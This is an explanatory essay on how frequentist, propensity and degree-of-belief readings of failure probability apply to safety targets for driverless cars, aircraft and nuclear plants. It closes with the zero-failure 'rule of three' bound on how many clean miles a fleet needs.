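# Frequentist Probability in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Systems

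## Failure rates, safety targets and the basic terms

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a human deciding each one. Engineers and regulators often state safety targets for such systems as very small probabilities of failure, such as one in a billion per hour or one in a hundred million per mile. They have long done the same for aircraft and power plants. On the frequentist reading, such a probability is the share of repeated trials in which the failure happens or would happen. This share is hard to estimate because failures this rare leave few or no cases to count.

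Suppose a company that runs a fleet of driverless cars claims that they have at most one fatal crash per hundred million miles. The facts that would make this claim true depend on which cars, roads and miles the number describes. They are distinct from the evidence that would entitle the company or a regulator to believe the claim.

A fleet's crash record can differ substantially from its underlying crash rate by chance. Suppose that fatal crashes occur independently and at a constant rate of two per hundred million miles, twice what the company claims. The fleet still has about a 14% chance of driving its first hundred million miles without a fatal crash. A fleet whose rate exactly matches the claim has about a 26% chance of two or more fatal crashes over the same distance.

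### What counts as a failure

*System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on certifying large aeroplanes, defines a failure as an occurrence after which a component, part or element no longer functions as intended. The definition covers both loss of function, such as a brake that does not respond, and malfunction, such as a brake that comes on by itself. An error, such as a designer's mistake or a pilot's wrong action, may cause a failure, but the FAA does not count it as one.

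Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) describe a similar chain for learned software in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*. A fault is the supposed cause of a change in the system's state, and that change may lead to a failure, in which the system stops performing its intended function. They warn that "error" has an unrelated meaning in machine-learning theory, where it measures how far a learned function is from the ideal one.

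Fatal crashes do not fit neatly into these terms. A driverless car that runs a red light because its camera has stopped working has failed in the FAA's sense. A second car runs the light because its training data included few lights of that design. None of its parts has broken, and the flaw is in how the company built it. A third car is waiting properly at the light when a lorry hits it from behind. It has not failed at all, though somebody may die. The company's claim covers all three cases because it counts outcomes regardless of cause.

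Counting outcomes requires a rule for what to include. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* (2026), from the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), explains the rule for the national census of fatal crashes. The census includes any crash that involves a motor vehicle on a trafficway and kills someone, inside or outside a vehicle, within 30 days. Aviation also uses a category between a failed part and a passenger's death, called a failure condition. The FAA defines this as a condition that is caused by one or more failures or errors and affects the aeroplane or people, taking into account the phase of flight, the weather and outside events.

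### Per mile, per hour, per demand

A failure rate is the probability, or the expected number, of failures per unit of use, and the sensible unit depends on how the system works. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, describes the convention of IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics. The convention uses the probability of failure per hour for software that runs continuously, and the probability of failure per demand for software that acts only when called on. Steering is a continuous function. Emergency braking, which may go unused for months, is an on-demand function, as are some of the protection systems in nuclear plants.

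Failure rates for a whole nuclear plant are usually given per year. Lederman's *Probabilistic safety assessment* tabulated core-melt probabilities for 22 plants in 1985, ranging from one in a million to two in a thousand per year. Lederman advised extreme caution in comparing them because the underlying studies used different models and assumptions.

Converting a rate per mile to a rate per hour requires the average speed. One fatal crash per hundred million miles is 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour at an average of 25 miles an hour, and 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour at 50. For an on-demand function, converting a failure rate per demand to a rate per mile requires knowing how often the demand arises. If a car's brakes fail once in 10,000 emergencies and the car meets an emergency every 10,000 miles, the brakes fail on average once in a hundred million miles.

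Over a single mile, the probability of a crash and the expected number of crashes are both tiny and practically equal. Over long distances they differ, and the expected number can exceed one, while a probability cannot. At the claimed rate, the expected number of fatal crashes for a fleet that drives 500 million miles is five.

### Two official figures

The best-known target in the field is civil aviation's one in a billion. The FAA sorts failure conditions by severity and gives each class a limit, on the order of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour for major conditions, 10⁻⁷ for hazardous ones and 10⁻⁹ for catastrophic ones. A catastrophic condition would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aeroplane. The FAA's term for 10⁻⁹ is "extremely improbable", which it uses for a condition it does not expect to occur in the total operational life of all aeroplanes of a type.

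The FAA defines "average probability per flight hour" in the form of a frequency, as the predicted number of times the condition will occur over the operating life of all aeroplanes of the type, divided by their predicted total flight hours. In practice, analysts calculate the probability for a typical flight of average length and divide it by that length.

The figure of 10⁻⁹ per hour came from rough estimates. In the 1940s, according to Lederman, the first probabilistic target for aviation was at most one accident per 100,000 flight hours. In the 1960s, British regulators certifying Concorde put the probability of a severe accident at about 10⁻⁶ per hour and guessed that a tenth of such accidents came from the design of the aircraft's systems. That left 10⁻⁷ per hour for all system-related catastrophes together. Adding up every hazard to check the total proved impractical, so the regulators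 assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁹ per hour.

The one-in-a-billion limit applies to a single failure condition, not to the aeroplane as a whole. If 1,000 aeroplanes of one type each fly 60,000 hours, a condition exactly at the limit is expected to occur 0.06 times in the life of the fleet, which fits "not anticipated". A hundred such conditions are expected to occur six times in total. The FAA states that the values are not accident-rate goals. It also requires that no single failure lead to a catastrophe, and it does not accept the number as sufficient where experience indicates that the condition can occur.

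The road figure, by contrast, is a record of what drivers have done, not a requirement. NHTSA projects 36,640 deaths on US roads in 2025, or 1.10 per hundred million vehicle miles, compared with 1.19 in 2024. Its newest estimate, in *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, is 16,750 deaths and a rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026. First-half rates tend to be lower than full-year rates. In 2025 the rate was 1.05 in each of the first two quarters and 1.15 in each of the last two, so the full-year rate of 1.10 is the safer benchmark.

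Even counts of deaths differ between organisations. *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026*, from the National Safety Council (NSC), a US non-profit, gives a rate of 1.12 for the same half of 2026. The gap between the two counts is as large as the improvement from 2024 to 2025.

Both organisations count deaths, whereas the driverless company counts fatal crashes. One crash can kill several people, so the rate of fatal crashes is somewhat lower than the rate of deaths. With this adjustment, American drivers already average roughly one fatal crash per hundred million miles.

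The two official figures cannot be usefully compared, even when both are expressed per hour. At 30 miles an hour, 1.10 deaths per hundred million miles comes to 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, some 330 times the aviation limit, but the road figure covers deaths from every cause, while the aviation limit covers one failure condition in one type of aeroplane.

### Probability, uncertainty and confidence

An urn can illustrate most of the remaining terms. Suppose it holds many balls, mostly white, some blue and a few red. Someone draws a ball, notes its colour, puts it back, shakes the urn and draws again. The frequentist probability of red is the share of draws that would come up red if the drawing went on indefinitely. It is a property of the urn and the way of drawing, and doesn't depend on what anyone believes.

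A degree of belief is a different kind of probability. It measures how much confidence a person has in a claim, or a method assigns to it, given stated information. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and covers it with a hand. A bystander gives heads a probability of one half, while a friend who has peeked gives it one or zero. The coin has already landed, and the probabilities differ only because the two people have different information. A frequentist would apply the one half to the practice of tossing, and would not speak of the probability that this particular coin is showing heads. There is a long-running dispute over which interpretation suits a failure probability.

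The urn example also illustrates two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty is variation between repeated trials. Even someone who knows the urn's exact contents cannot predict which draw will be red. Epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge about a fixed fact, here the share of red balls. For the driverless fleet, uncertainty about the mile on which the next fatal crash will happen is aleatory, and uncertainty about the crash rate is epistemic. The company learns more about the rate as the fleet drives more miles, but the timing of individual crashes remains just as random.

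Someone must choose the fleet's reference class, which is the group of cases in which one counts a frequency. It might be every mile the fleet drives, or only its miles in one city at night. The operational profile is the probability distribution of the situations that the cars encounter in use. It corresponds to the mixture in the urn, and it can change with the city or season.

A confidence bound is a limit computed from data by a procedure that is right in at least a stated share of repeated samples. If 300 draws have produced no red ball, the standard 95% procedure gives an upper bound of about one in a hundred for the share of red balls. Ladkin describes a confidence level of 95% as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the property in question holds. This is stronger than the strict definition, which applies the 95% to the procedure and not to the particular bound it produced.

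Suppose, for example, that the true share of red is two in a hundred. About one in 430 runs of 300 draws will then contain no red, and in those runs the bound of one in a hundred is false, not 95% likely to be true. The procedure still meets its 95% confidence level because samples that produce a false bound are rare enough.

A bound on the failure rate would be only one claim among several in the company's safety argument for putting its cars on the road. A safety argument, which many engineers call a safety case, is a structured case, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The company's argument might combine its driving record with simulator tests, an analysis of what happens when a sensor fails, and a plan for withdrawing the cars if crashes accumulate.

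### Two things called calibration

Statisticians and engineers use "calibration" for two properties that are easy to confuse. One, forecast calibration, is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the forecast events happen. If, on thousands of separate occasions, the software in a driverless car gives a 10% probability that a pedestrian will step off the kerb, pedestrians should step off on about a tenth of those occasions, which anyone with the logs can check.

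The other property, coverage, belongs to procedures that produce intervals or sets. It is the share of repeated uses in which the interval or set contains the true value. Suppose a thousand companies each use the same procedure to compute a 95% upper bound on the crash rate of their own fleet. If the procedure has at least 95% coverage, about 950 or more of the true rates should lie at or below their bounds. The companies cannot check this from their logs, because nobody observes a true crash rate. Confidence in the coverage depends on a mathematical proof and on whether the proof's assumptions fit the fleets.

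One property does not imply the other. A company's software can make extremely well-calibrated forecasts of pedestrian movement even if the company bounds its crash rate with a procedure that gives a wrong bound half the time.

### Three forms of an uncertainty statement

A statement of uncertainty about the fleet can give a single number, a set of probabilities or a set of outcomes. The table shows an example of each and what would make it correct if probability means frequency.

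| Form | The urn | The fleet | Right if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single number | One ball in a hundred is red | The probability of a fatal crash on a mile is 10⁻⁸ | The number equals the frequency |
| Set of probabilities | Between none and two in a hundred are red | That probability lies between 0.3 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁸ | The set includes the frequency |
| Set of outcomes | The next ball will be white or blue | In two seconds the pedestrian will be somewhere in this patch of road | The set contains the outcome as often as stated |

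Set-valued uncertainty is uncertainty expressed as a set of numbers or distributions instead of a single one. The simplest set of probabilities is an interval. A credal set, which is more general, is a set of probability distributions that are all treated as possible. Mathematicians usually take it to be closed and convex, so that it includes every mixture of its members. If three analysts put the probability of a sensor failure on a given trip at one, two and five in a million, and the company has no reason to prefer any of them, the failure's lower probability is the smallest value, one in a million, and its upper probability is the largest, five in a million.

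A prediction set is a set of possible outcomes built to contain the next outcome with at least a stated frequency. That frequency is the only probability involved, because the set doesn't assign probabilities to individual outcomes. The set's size can vary with the situation. It may cover only a small patch of road for a pedestrian standing at a bus stop, and a much larger one for a child running after a ball.

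## Whether a failure probability is a frequency, a propensity or a degree of belief

On the frequentist reading, the driverless-car company's claim is right if fatal crashes happen at most once per hundred million miles. This could mean the frequency in the miles the fleet has driven so far, in all the miles it will ever drive, or, arguably, in a hypothetical endless run of miles. Some philosophers and engineers reject all three and take the probability to be a physical tendency of the cars and their surroundings, or a measure of somebody's confidence.

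The philosopher Alan Hájek has made the most thorough case against both forms of frequentism. Hájek (1996), in *“Mises redux” — Redux*, gave fifteen arguments against finite frequentism, which defines probability as a frequency among actual events. He later gave fifteen more against hypothetical frequentism, which defines it as a frequency in an imagined infinite series. Steeger (2022), in *Hypothetical frequencies as approximations*, describes both positions and answers the arguments against hypothetical frequentism with a modified frequentism.

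### The frequency in the actual record

Finite frequentism defines the probability of an attribute A in a finite reference class B as the relative frequency with which A actually occurs in B. If B is every mile the fleet ever drives and A is a fatal crash, the probability is the number of miles with a fatal crash divided by the total number of miles.

If a fleet's fatal-crash probability is the actual frequency of fatal crashes over all the miles it ever drives, then a fleet with no fatal crashes has a probability of exactly zero, however far it drove. A prototype retired after ten laps of a car park has the same probability as a fleet that finishes a billion miles without a death. A fleet's probability would also stay at zero if the company happened to retire it the day before it would have had its first fatal crash.

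One of Hájek's arguments is that probabilities cannot simply be finite frequencies, because a frequency in n trials must be a whole number divided by n, and science uses probabilities that do not have this form, including irrational ones. Irrational numbers may not matter to an engineer, but when failures are rare, the gaps between possible frequencies are large compared with the failure rate. A fleet that drives 50 million miles in its life can have a rate of zero, two, four and so on fatal crashes per hundred million miles, but not one, which is the figure the company names.

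The definition also makes it impossible to attribute a fleet's safety record to luck. Suppose two companies buy identical cars, run identical software on the same streets, and each drive 50 million miles. One fleet has a fatal crash and the other has none. Most engineers would attribute the difference to chance. A finite frequentist has to conclude that the first fleet was more dangerous, because its frequency of fatal crashes was higher and, on this definition, that frequency is the probability. For the same reason, a regulator using the definition could not conclude that a fleet was dangerous but had avoided crashes by luck.

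Steeger quotes Hájek's slogan "Finite frequentism: good methodology, bad analysis". Counting crashes is a sensible way to learn about a crash probability, but because the count is evidence about the probability, it cannot be the probability itself.

### The frequency in an endless series of trips

Hypothetical frequentism separates probability from observed frequency by imagining that the trials go on forever. An attribute A has probability p in a reference class B if and only if the relative frequency of A would approach p as a limit if B were infinite. Let f(N) be the share of the first N miles that contain a fatal crash. The probability of a fatal crash in a mile is then the limit of f(N) as N goes to infinity. This probability can take any value from zero to one, and it can be positive even for a fleet that never actually crashes.

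But nobody can observe the limit, because it does not depend on any finite initial part of the series. Suppose that a fleet drives 500 million miles without a fatal crash and then, in the imagined continuation, has one every thousand miles. After N further miles, the frequency is about N/1,000 divided by (N + 500 million), which approaches one in a thousand as N grows. Any finite record is logically compatible with any limit, which is one reason why Hájek thinks hypothetical frequentism abandons empiricism.

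The objection that a rate of one in a thousand makes 500 million clean miles extremely improbable is correct, but it relies on the notion of probability that the limit was supposed to define. The law of large numbers involves a similar circularity, since the frequency in independent trials with a constant probability converges to that probability *with probability one*. Steeger accepts this circularity as a harmless sign that frequentism is self-consistent, but concedes that it does not prove that the frequencies converge.

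There may also be no fact about what the endless series would contain. The cars would have to keep driving after the sun had died. Hájek borrows a comparison from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, that asking how a coin toss that never happens would have landed is like asking for the mass of a tenth planet. The frequency is also not guaranteed to settle down. Suppose a fleet alternates between hard conditions, with two fatal crashes per hundred million miles, and easy ones, with one. Each hard stretch is followed by an easy stretch of equal length, and each such pair is twice as long as the pair before. The overall rate then swings for ever between 1.5 and about 1.67 per hundred million miles and has no limit, even though the fleet has a definite crash rate at every moment.

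Hájek points out that reordering an infinite list can change its limiting frequencies, which cannot happen to the frequencies in a finite list. Suppose an endless series of miles has one fatal crash in every hundred million. It contains infinitely many miles with a crash and infinitely many without, so someone could list the two kinds alternately. Every mile would still appear exactly once, but the limiting frequency of crashes would be one half. With a billion clean miles between crashes, it would be about one in a billion. So if a fleet's safety depends on its trips and not on the order in which somebody lists them, it cannot be a limiting frequency.

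A frequency interpretation needs trials that are alike, but real trials differ. Hájek gives the example of a darts player who improves with practice and gains or loses confidence with each throw, so that no single series of throws shows the player's probability of hitting the bullseye now. A fleet of autonomous cars changes in the same way when engineers update the software or a city rebuilds a junction. A frequentist could instead imagine the current version of the cars driving the current streets forever. Hájek argues that the conditions held fixed would then seem to determine the probability, making the frequency an "idle wheel".

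### Limits as approximations

Steeger accepts much of this but denies that it refutes frequentism. The reply uses the philosopher of science John Norton's distinction between an approximation, which describes a real thing inexactly, and an idealisation, which is a separate, possibly fictitious thing that resembles the real one. Scientists often use an infinite limit as an approximation even when no sensible infinite object exists.

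A sphere of radius r has a surface-to-volume ratio of 3/r, which approaches zero as r grows. Zero is a good approximation for a very large sphere, though there is no infinite sphere for which it is exactly true. In other cases the infinite object exists, but its ratio differs from the limit. As a ball of radius one is stretched along one axis into an ever longer ellipsoid, its ratio approaches 3π/4, or about 2.36. The ellipsoid becomes an infinite cylinder in the limit, but the cylinder's ratio is 2 when calculated from ever longer finite cylinders. The limit of 3π/4 is still an excellent approximation for long ellipsoids, while the infinite cylinder's ratio is a poor one.

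Steeger treats limiting frequencies in the same way. On this view, the probability of A in a finite class B is p if p is the limiting frequency of A in an infinite sequence chosen to represent B and lies within a stated tolerance, ε, of the actual frequency of A in B. The sequence only serves to specify p, so any sequence with the right limit will do and its order no longer matters. Nobody has to believe that cars could drive for ever, just as a physicist can derive a gas law by letting the number of particles go to infinity without believing in an infinite gas.

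Richard von Mises, the mathematician whose frequentism Steeger adapts, also required the infinite sequence to be random. A fleet that crashed on exactly every hundred-millionth mile would have the right limit, but anyone could avoid the next crash by parking the car in time. Von Mises therefore required the limit to stay the same in any subsequence picked out by an admissible rule, such as "every seventh mile". Nobody has found a satisfactory general definition of an admissible rule, and Steeger drops the requirement. Steeger's position then consists of a claim about how often things happen and a derivation of the usual laws of probability as approximate laws of such frequencies.

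This works well for common events. Steeger's example is coin tossing, where Persi Diaconis and colleagues found that a coin lands on the side it started from about 51% of the time. With a tolerance of 0.05, one half is still an acceptable probability. Someone who wants a tolerance below 0.01 and has data from about 250,000 tosses needs a better description.

A suitable tolerance is much harder to choose for rare failures. The aeroplane type in the earlier aviation example flies 60 million hours in its whole life, so the actual frequency of a given failure condition can only be zero, one in 60 million (about 1.7 × 10⁻⁸), or a multiple of that. Suppose an engineer puts the probability at 10⁻⁹. If the tolerance is smaller than 10⁻⁹, the statement is false in every possible history of the type, because no possible frequency is close enough. If the tolerance is 10⁻⁹ or more, the statement is true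 whenever the condition never occurs, but so is the statement that the probability is zero. No choice of tolerance therefore makes it possible to distinguish a probability of 10⁻⁹ from zero using the type's own record.

Steeger offers a solution based on the harder case of a coin that someone tosses once and destroys, where the frequentist may appeal to what would have happened in a large but finite number of tosses. The engineer can likewise imagine many more aeroplanes of the same type. By the usual formula, √(p(1 − p)/N), the typical deviation of the observed frequency from a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour shrinks to a tenth of that rate at about 10¹¹ flight hours, some 1,700 times the life of the real type. This assumes far less than an infinite fleet does, and it avoids the problems of ordering and of missing limits. But the engineer must still explain why the imagined aeroplanes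 would fail at one rate and not another, and that explanation will have to be about how the real aeroplanes work.

### Propensity

Propensity theories define probability as the tendency of a physical set-up to produce a certain outcome, much as fragility is the tendency of a glass to break. Karl Popper proposed the idea in the 1950s, largely to make sense of probabilities for single events in quantum physics. A set-up can have a propensity even if it runs only once, so tomorrow's first trip to the airport has its own crash probability. The theory also fits the way engineers expect to explain crash rates. Good brakes and good software give the fleet a weak tendency to crash, and this tendency explains why crashes are rare.

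Antony Eagle, in *Twenty-One Arguments Against Propensity Analyses of Probability* (2004), presented the main difficulty as a dilemma. An account of probability as a disposition either fails to explain what probability is, or explains it in a way that is no use in science or as a guide to what to believe. Suppose the company announces that its cars have a crash propensity of 10⁻⁸ per mile, and a regulator asks what the number measures. The company might answer that it is the frequency the cars would produce if they drove for long enough, which brings back hypothetical frequentism and its problems. Or it might answer that propensity is a basic physical quantity that nobody can define in other terms. Then the regulator has no reason to expect about one crash in a hundred million miles, or to worry more about a propensity of 10⁻⁶.

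The propensity interpretation also has difficulty with the probability of a cause given its effect. An investigator can use Bayes' theorem to calculate the probability that a camera had failed, given that the car crashed, but a crash has no tendency to produce a camera failure that came before it. Paul Humphreys raised this problem in the 1980s, and it suggests that at least some ordinary probabilities are not propensities.

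A deterministic program gives the same output whenever it receives the same inputs at the same times, so its propensity to fail on a fully specified trip is either zero or one. A failure probability such as 10⁻⁸ can only come from variation in what the car encounters, together with any randomness in the hardware. If that probability is a propensity, it is a property of the cars and the city together, and a company that moves its fleet to another city cannot assume that it will stay the same.

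### The dispute in risk analysis

Risk analysts had to put numbers on reactor accidents that had never happened, before philosophers had settled what a probability is. Kaplan and Garrick (1981) argued in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* that the frequentists and their opponents were both right but were using the same word for different things. Kaplan and Garrick reserved "frequency" for the outcome of repeated trials, including trials that exist only as a thought experiment, and "probability" for a numerical measure of a state of knowledge.

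They used a lottery basket to give probability a scale. The basket holds 1,000 thoroughly mixed coupons, numbered from 1 to 1,000, and someone is about to draw one blindfolded. They defined a probability of 0.632 as the confidence you have that the number will be 632 or less. If you then give a horse a probability of 0.632 of winning tomorrow, everybody knows how confident you are, although the race will happen only once. A frequency fixes the scale, as a standard metre fixes a scale of length, and the analyst can then use the scale where there are no frequencies.

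A safety analyst needs both frequency and degree of belief, because the frequency of a rare failure is unknown. Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, distinguishes three ways to state how likely a scenario is. The analyst can give a frequency for something that happens repeatedly, or a probability, meaning a degree of confidence, for a single event such as a mission to Mars. The third format, "probability of frequency", applies when trials are repeatable, at least in thought, but nobody has carried them out. The analyst then draws a probability curve over the possible frequencies. Kaplan considers this format the most general and useful of the three.

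Suppose an analyst thinks the driverless fleet's rate of fatal crashes per hundred million miles could be 0.5, 1 or 5, with probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%. The rates are frequencies and represent aleatory uncertainty, while the percentages are degrees of belief and represent epistemic uncertainty.

The analyst is 90% confident that the company's claim of at most one per hundred million miles is true. Yet the average of the three rates, weighted by their probabilities, is 1.15 per hundred million miles, which is above the claimed limit. Both statements are correct, and a report that gives only one could lead the regulator to underestimate or overestimate the risk.

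The curve also shows how little an analyst may learn from a clean record. Kaplan gives the example of a hundred laboratory mice that receive a low dose of a chemical, and none of them falls ill. The result helps to exclude some values for the true fraction of illness but is too weak to identify the right one. If one mouse in ten were susceptible, the chance of no illness would be about three in 100,000, so the analyst can all but rule that fraction out. The chance would be 90% if the fraction were one in a thousand and 99% if it were one in ten thousand, so the experiment hardly distinguishes between these two. Similarly, ten million clean miles all but rule out a rate of one per million miles for the fleet, but hardly distinguish between one per hundred million and one per billion.

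The compromise has two weak points. Kaplan and Garrick call a frequency a "hard" measurable number even when the experiment is imaginary, but Hájek directs the arguments about missing facts and missing limits at such experiments. This hardly matters for the mice, because someone could test ten thousand more. But if an aeroplane type will fly only 60 million hours in total, the "hard" number is the frequency in a fleet that nobody will build.

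The other weak point is the claim that the curve is objective. Kaplan holds that the evidence determines the curve through Bayes' theorem, with no room for personality, and cites the physicist Edwin Jaynes, who held that two reasoners with exactly the same knowledge must assign the same probabilities. Bayes' theorem gives a rule for revising a curve in the light of evidence, but it doesn't supply the starting curve, which can determine most of the answer when failures are rare. Two analysts may see the same hundred healthy mice, apply the theorem correctly, and still differ by a factor of ten over how dangerous the dose is.

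George Apostolakis, a nuclear engineer, argued in *The Concept of Probability in Safety Assessments of Technological Systems* (1990) that probability is always a degree of belief, and that this is the right framework for rare events because it lets analysts combine expert opinion with test results and statistics. An analyst who takes this view can still use a model in which crashes occur at a constant rate. The rate is a parameter of that model of the world, a probability distribution over its possible values expresses the analyst's state of knowledge, and observed frequencies are evidence that changes the distribution.

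The calculations can be identical to those in the two-level scheme, but the rate has a different status. Kaplan and Garrick treat it as a fact that a long enough experiment would reveal, whereas Apostolakis treats it as part of a model that may be good or bad, so an analyst who doubts the model must express that doubt as well. A constant crash rate may be a poor model for a fleet whose software changes every month, in which case a probability distribution over the rate alone will understate the analyst's uncertainty.

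Stephen Watson's *The Meaning of Probability in Probabilistic Safety Analysis* (1994) warned against interpreting the results of such an analysis as physical properties of a plant. If two competent teams weigh a reactor vessel and disagree about its mass, one of them has made a mistake, but they can disagree about a core-melt probability because they chose different models or experts. Lederman's caution about comparing core-melt figures had the same basis. Watson preferred to treat a safety analysis as a reasoned argument about the plant.

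A plant with two independent cooling pumps differs physically from a plant with one, whatever anybody believes, and there is a good sense in which it is safer. Watson's point still applies to the probability that both pumps will fail together, which depends on what the analysts assumed about shared power supplies, maintenance errors and floods.

Terje Aven, a Norwegian risk researcher, has examined what either reading requires of the people who produce and use the numbers. His example is an offshore installation that will process oil and gas (Aven, 2010). Everyone agrees that there is some risk of fire, explosion and spills, but it is much harder to say precisely what the risk is. The traditional statistical approach treats it as a relative frequency, which the assessment aims to estimate accurately.

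A single installation does not have a frequency of explosions in any useful sense, so the analyst has to imagine a population of similar ones. Aven and colleagues have stressed elsewhere that this population is a construction. The analyst must decide whether the imagined installations share the same crew, weather and maintenance budget, or only the same design. If they were identical in every respect, all or none would explode, but if they differ too much, the frequency no longer describes the installation being assessed. The driverless-vehicle company faces the same choice when it decides which trips count as similar.

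Reading the probability as a degree of belief avoids the imagined population but makes the number depend on the analyst's background knowledge. Aven and colleagues write this as P(A | K), the probability of A given knowledge K, and insist that K matters as much as P. An analyst might give a sensor a one-in-a-million chance of failing on a trip because ten million trips have shown about ten failures. A second analyst might give another sensor the same chance because the figure appears in the supplier's brochure. The probabilities are equal, but a sensible engineer would not treat the sensors the same way, because the evidence for the first is much stronger.

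The same work points to a gap between the analyst who assigns a probability and the official who has to act on it. If the number were a measurement, the official could just use it. If it is the analyst's degree of belief, the official may reasonably ask why that belief should decide whether the cars can use public streets. Kaplan and Garrick had already accepted that risk is relative to the observer. Their example is a man who sees no danger in reaching into his mailbox because he doesn't know that someone has put a rattlesnake in it. They add that attempts to define an absolute risk always end with somebody else's perceived risk. An official who accepts this will want to see the analyst's assumptions and evidence, and to know what other probabilities the analyst might have assigned.

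### Exchangeability

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who held that probabilities exist only in people's heads, explained why frequencies matter so much even if probability is only belief. His explanation relies on a property of beliefs called exchangeability. An analyst's beliefs about a series of trials are exchangeable if no reordering of the results changes the probability the analyst assigns to them. For example, the analyst must consider failure on the first trip and success on the second exactly as probable as success on the first and failure on the second.

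Exchangeable trials need not be independent. Suppose the analyst thinks that a sensor fails on either 1% or 3% of trips, and considers the two rates equally likely. The probability of a failure followed by a success is the average of 0.01 × 0.99 and 0.03 × 0.97, which is 0.0195. The probability of a success followed by a failure is the same, so the order of the results doesn't matter. But the trips are not independent. The analyst gives a failure a probability of 2% before any trip and 2.5% after one failure, because the failure makes the 3% rate more likely.

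De Finetti proved that something like this example is always available. If someone's beliefs about an endless series of yes-or-no trials are exchangeable, that person must assign probabilities exactly as if there were an unknown rate θ, constant from trial to trial, with a probability curve F over its possible values. The probability of any particular sequence with k failures in n trials is

∫ θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dF(θ).

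The integral averages over the possible rates, and the sensor example is the special case with two rates. The person must also be certain that the frequency of failures will converge, and F describes the person's beliefs about the limit.

So anyone with exchangeable beliefs can talk about an unknown failure rate as a frequentist does, and learn about it by counting. The rate follows from a judgement about which differences between trials are irrelevant, so De Finetti did not have to suppose that it exists in the cars. The theorem also explains how people who start with different curves can end up agreeing. As results accumulate, their expectations move towards the observed frequency, provided none of them ruled it out at the start. But for failures that happen once in a billion hours, results accumulate extremely slowly.

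The theorem shows why the rearranged list in Hájek's problem of ordering seems like a trick to an engineer. To turn a crash rate of one in a hundred million miles into one half, somebody had to know which miles contained crashes and sort them accordingly. If the rearrangement is fixed before anyone sees the results, an analyst with exchangeable beliefs is certain that the limiting frequency will stay the same. That certainty is itself a degree of belief, so the theorem does not justify hypothetical frequentism as a definition of probability.

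The result holds exactly only for series that could continue indefinitely. For example, suppose two balls are drawn without replacement from an urn that holds one red and one white ball. Both orders are equally probable, so the draws are exchangeable. But a red ball on the first draw rules out red on the second, and no unknown constant rate produces that. The discrepancy is usually negligible for long series.

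A more serious question is whether anyone should hold exchangeable beliefs about a fleet, since such beliefs ignore the order in which crashes occur. An analyst who holds them must treat ten crashes spread evenly over a year as exactly as probable as ten crashes in the week after a software update, and must draw the same conclusion from both. A competent investigator would examine the update in the second case. The analyst can instead treat trips as exchangeable only within each software version, city or season, but then has to decide which trips to regard as exchangeable, much as a frequentist has to choose a reference class.

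### What one in a billion commits an engineer to

The FAA's definition of average probability per flight hour looks thoroughly frequentist, but the engineer who signs the document still has to decide what the figure averages over. A failure condition with a probability of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour is expected to cause 0.06 catastrophes in 60 million hours. No aeroplane type can have a fraction of a catastrophe, so the figure must be an average, either over many imagined lives of the type or over the possibilities that an analyst has weighed.

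The difference between these interpretations is easiest to see after a failure. Suppose an engineer assigns a probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour to a catastrophic failure condition, which then occurs once in the type's 60 million hours of operation.

| Position | What the engineer meant by 10⁻⁹ | After one occurrence |
|---|---|---|
| Finite frequentism | One in a billion of the hours actually flown will contain the failure | The statement was false, since the frequency is at least 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
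| Hypothetical frequentism | The share of hours with a failure would settle at one in a billion if the aeroplanes flew for ever | The statement may be true, since a type with that rate has a 6% chance of at least one occurrence |
| Limits as approximations | One in a billion is close to the share in a very large but finite imagined fleet | The statement may be true, depending on what the larger fleet would do |
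| Propensity | The aeroplane and its surroundings have a tendency of that strength to fail in each hour | The statement may be true, and the investigation should look for a stronger tendency |
| Probability of frequency, from Kaplan and Garrick | One in a billion is the average, or some other stated point, of a curve over possible frequencies | The curve shifts towards higher frequencies |
| Degree of belief | The engineer was as confident of a failure in a given hour as of drawing one marked coupon from a billion | The engineer must revise the number and re-examine the knowledge behind it |

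A single accident can refute only the finite frequentist's claim, and that claim could not have been exactly true of this type anyway. On the other readings, the engineer can respond to the accident by maintaining that the original number is still correct or by saying that it was reasonable at the time. Regulators have good reason to dislike this. The FAA's refusal to rely on the number where experience indicates that the condition can occur is a sensible precaution on any of the readings.

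Observed frequencies can still test degrees of belief, however, because engineers state so many of them. As in the earlier example, a hundred catastrophic conditions at exactly 10⁻⁹ should produce about six events in the life of the type. If the conditions are independent and the numbers are right, the chance of twenty or more events is about five in a million. Twenty events would therefore be strong evidence that the engineers had been overconfident, even if no individual number was ever shown to be wrong.

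## How much operating experience a rare failure rate requires

A fleet's best possible record is one with no failures. A short calculation shows how long that record must be to support a claim of a very small failure rate.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose that every mile has the same probability p of a fatal crash, and that the outcome of one mile has no effect on any other. The probability of completing one mile safely is 1 − p, so the probability of completing n miles safely is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean record of n miles would have a probability of exactly 5%:

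(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and ln 0.05 is about −3.0, so

n ≈ 3/p.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. At a rate of p, a fleet would have three fatal crashes on average over this distance. If a fleet drives n miles without a fatal crash, the upper bound on its rate is 3/n. The same rule gave the bound of one in a hundred for the urn after 300 draws without a red ball.

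A fleet needs about 272 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than the 2025 US figure of 1.10 per hundred million miles. To support its claim of at most one fatal crash per hundred million miles with the same confidence, the driverless company needs 300 million miles without a fatal crash.

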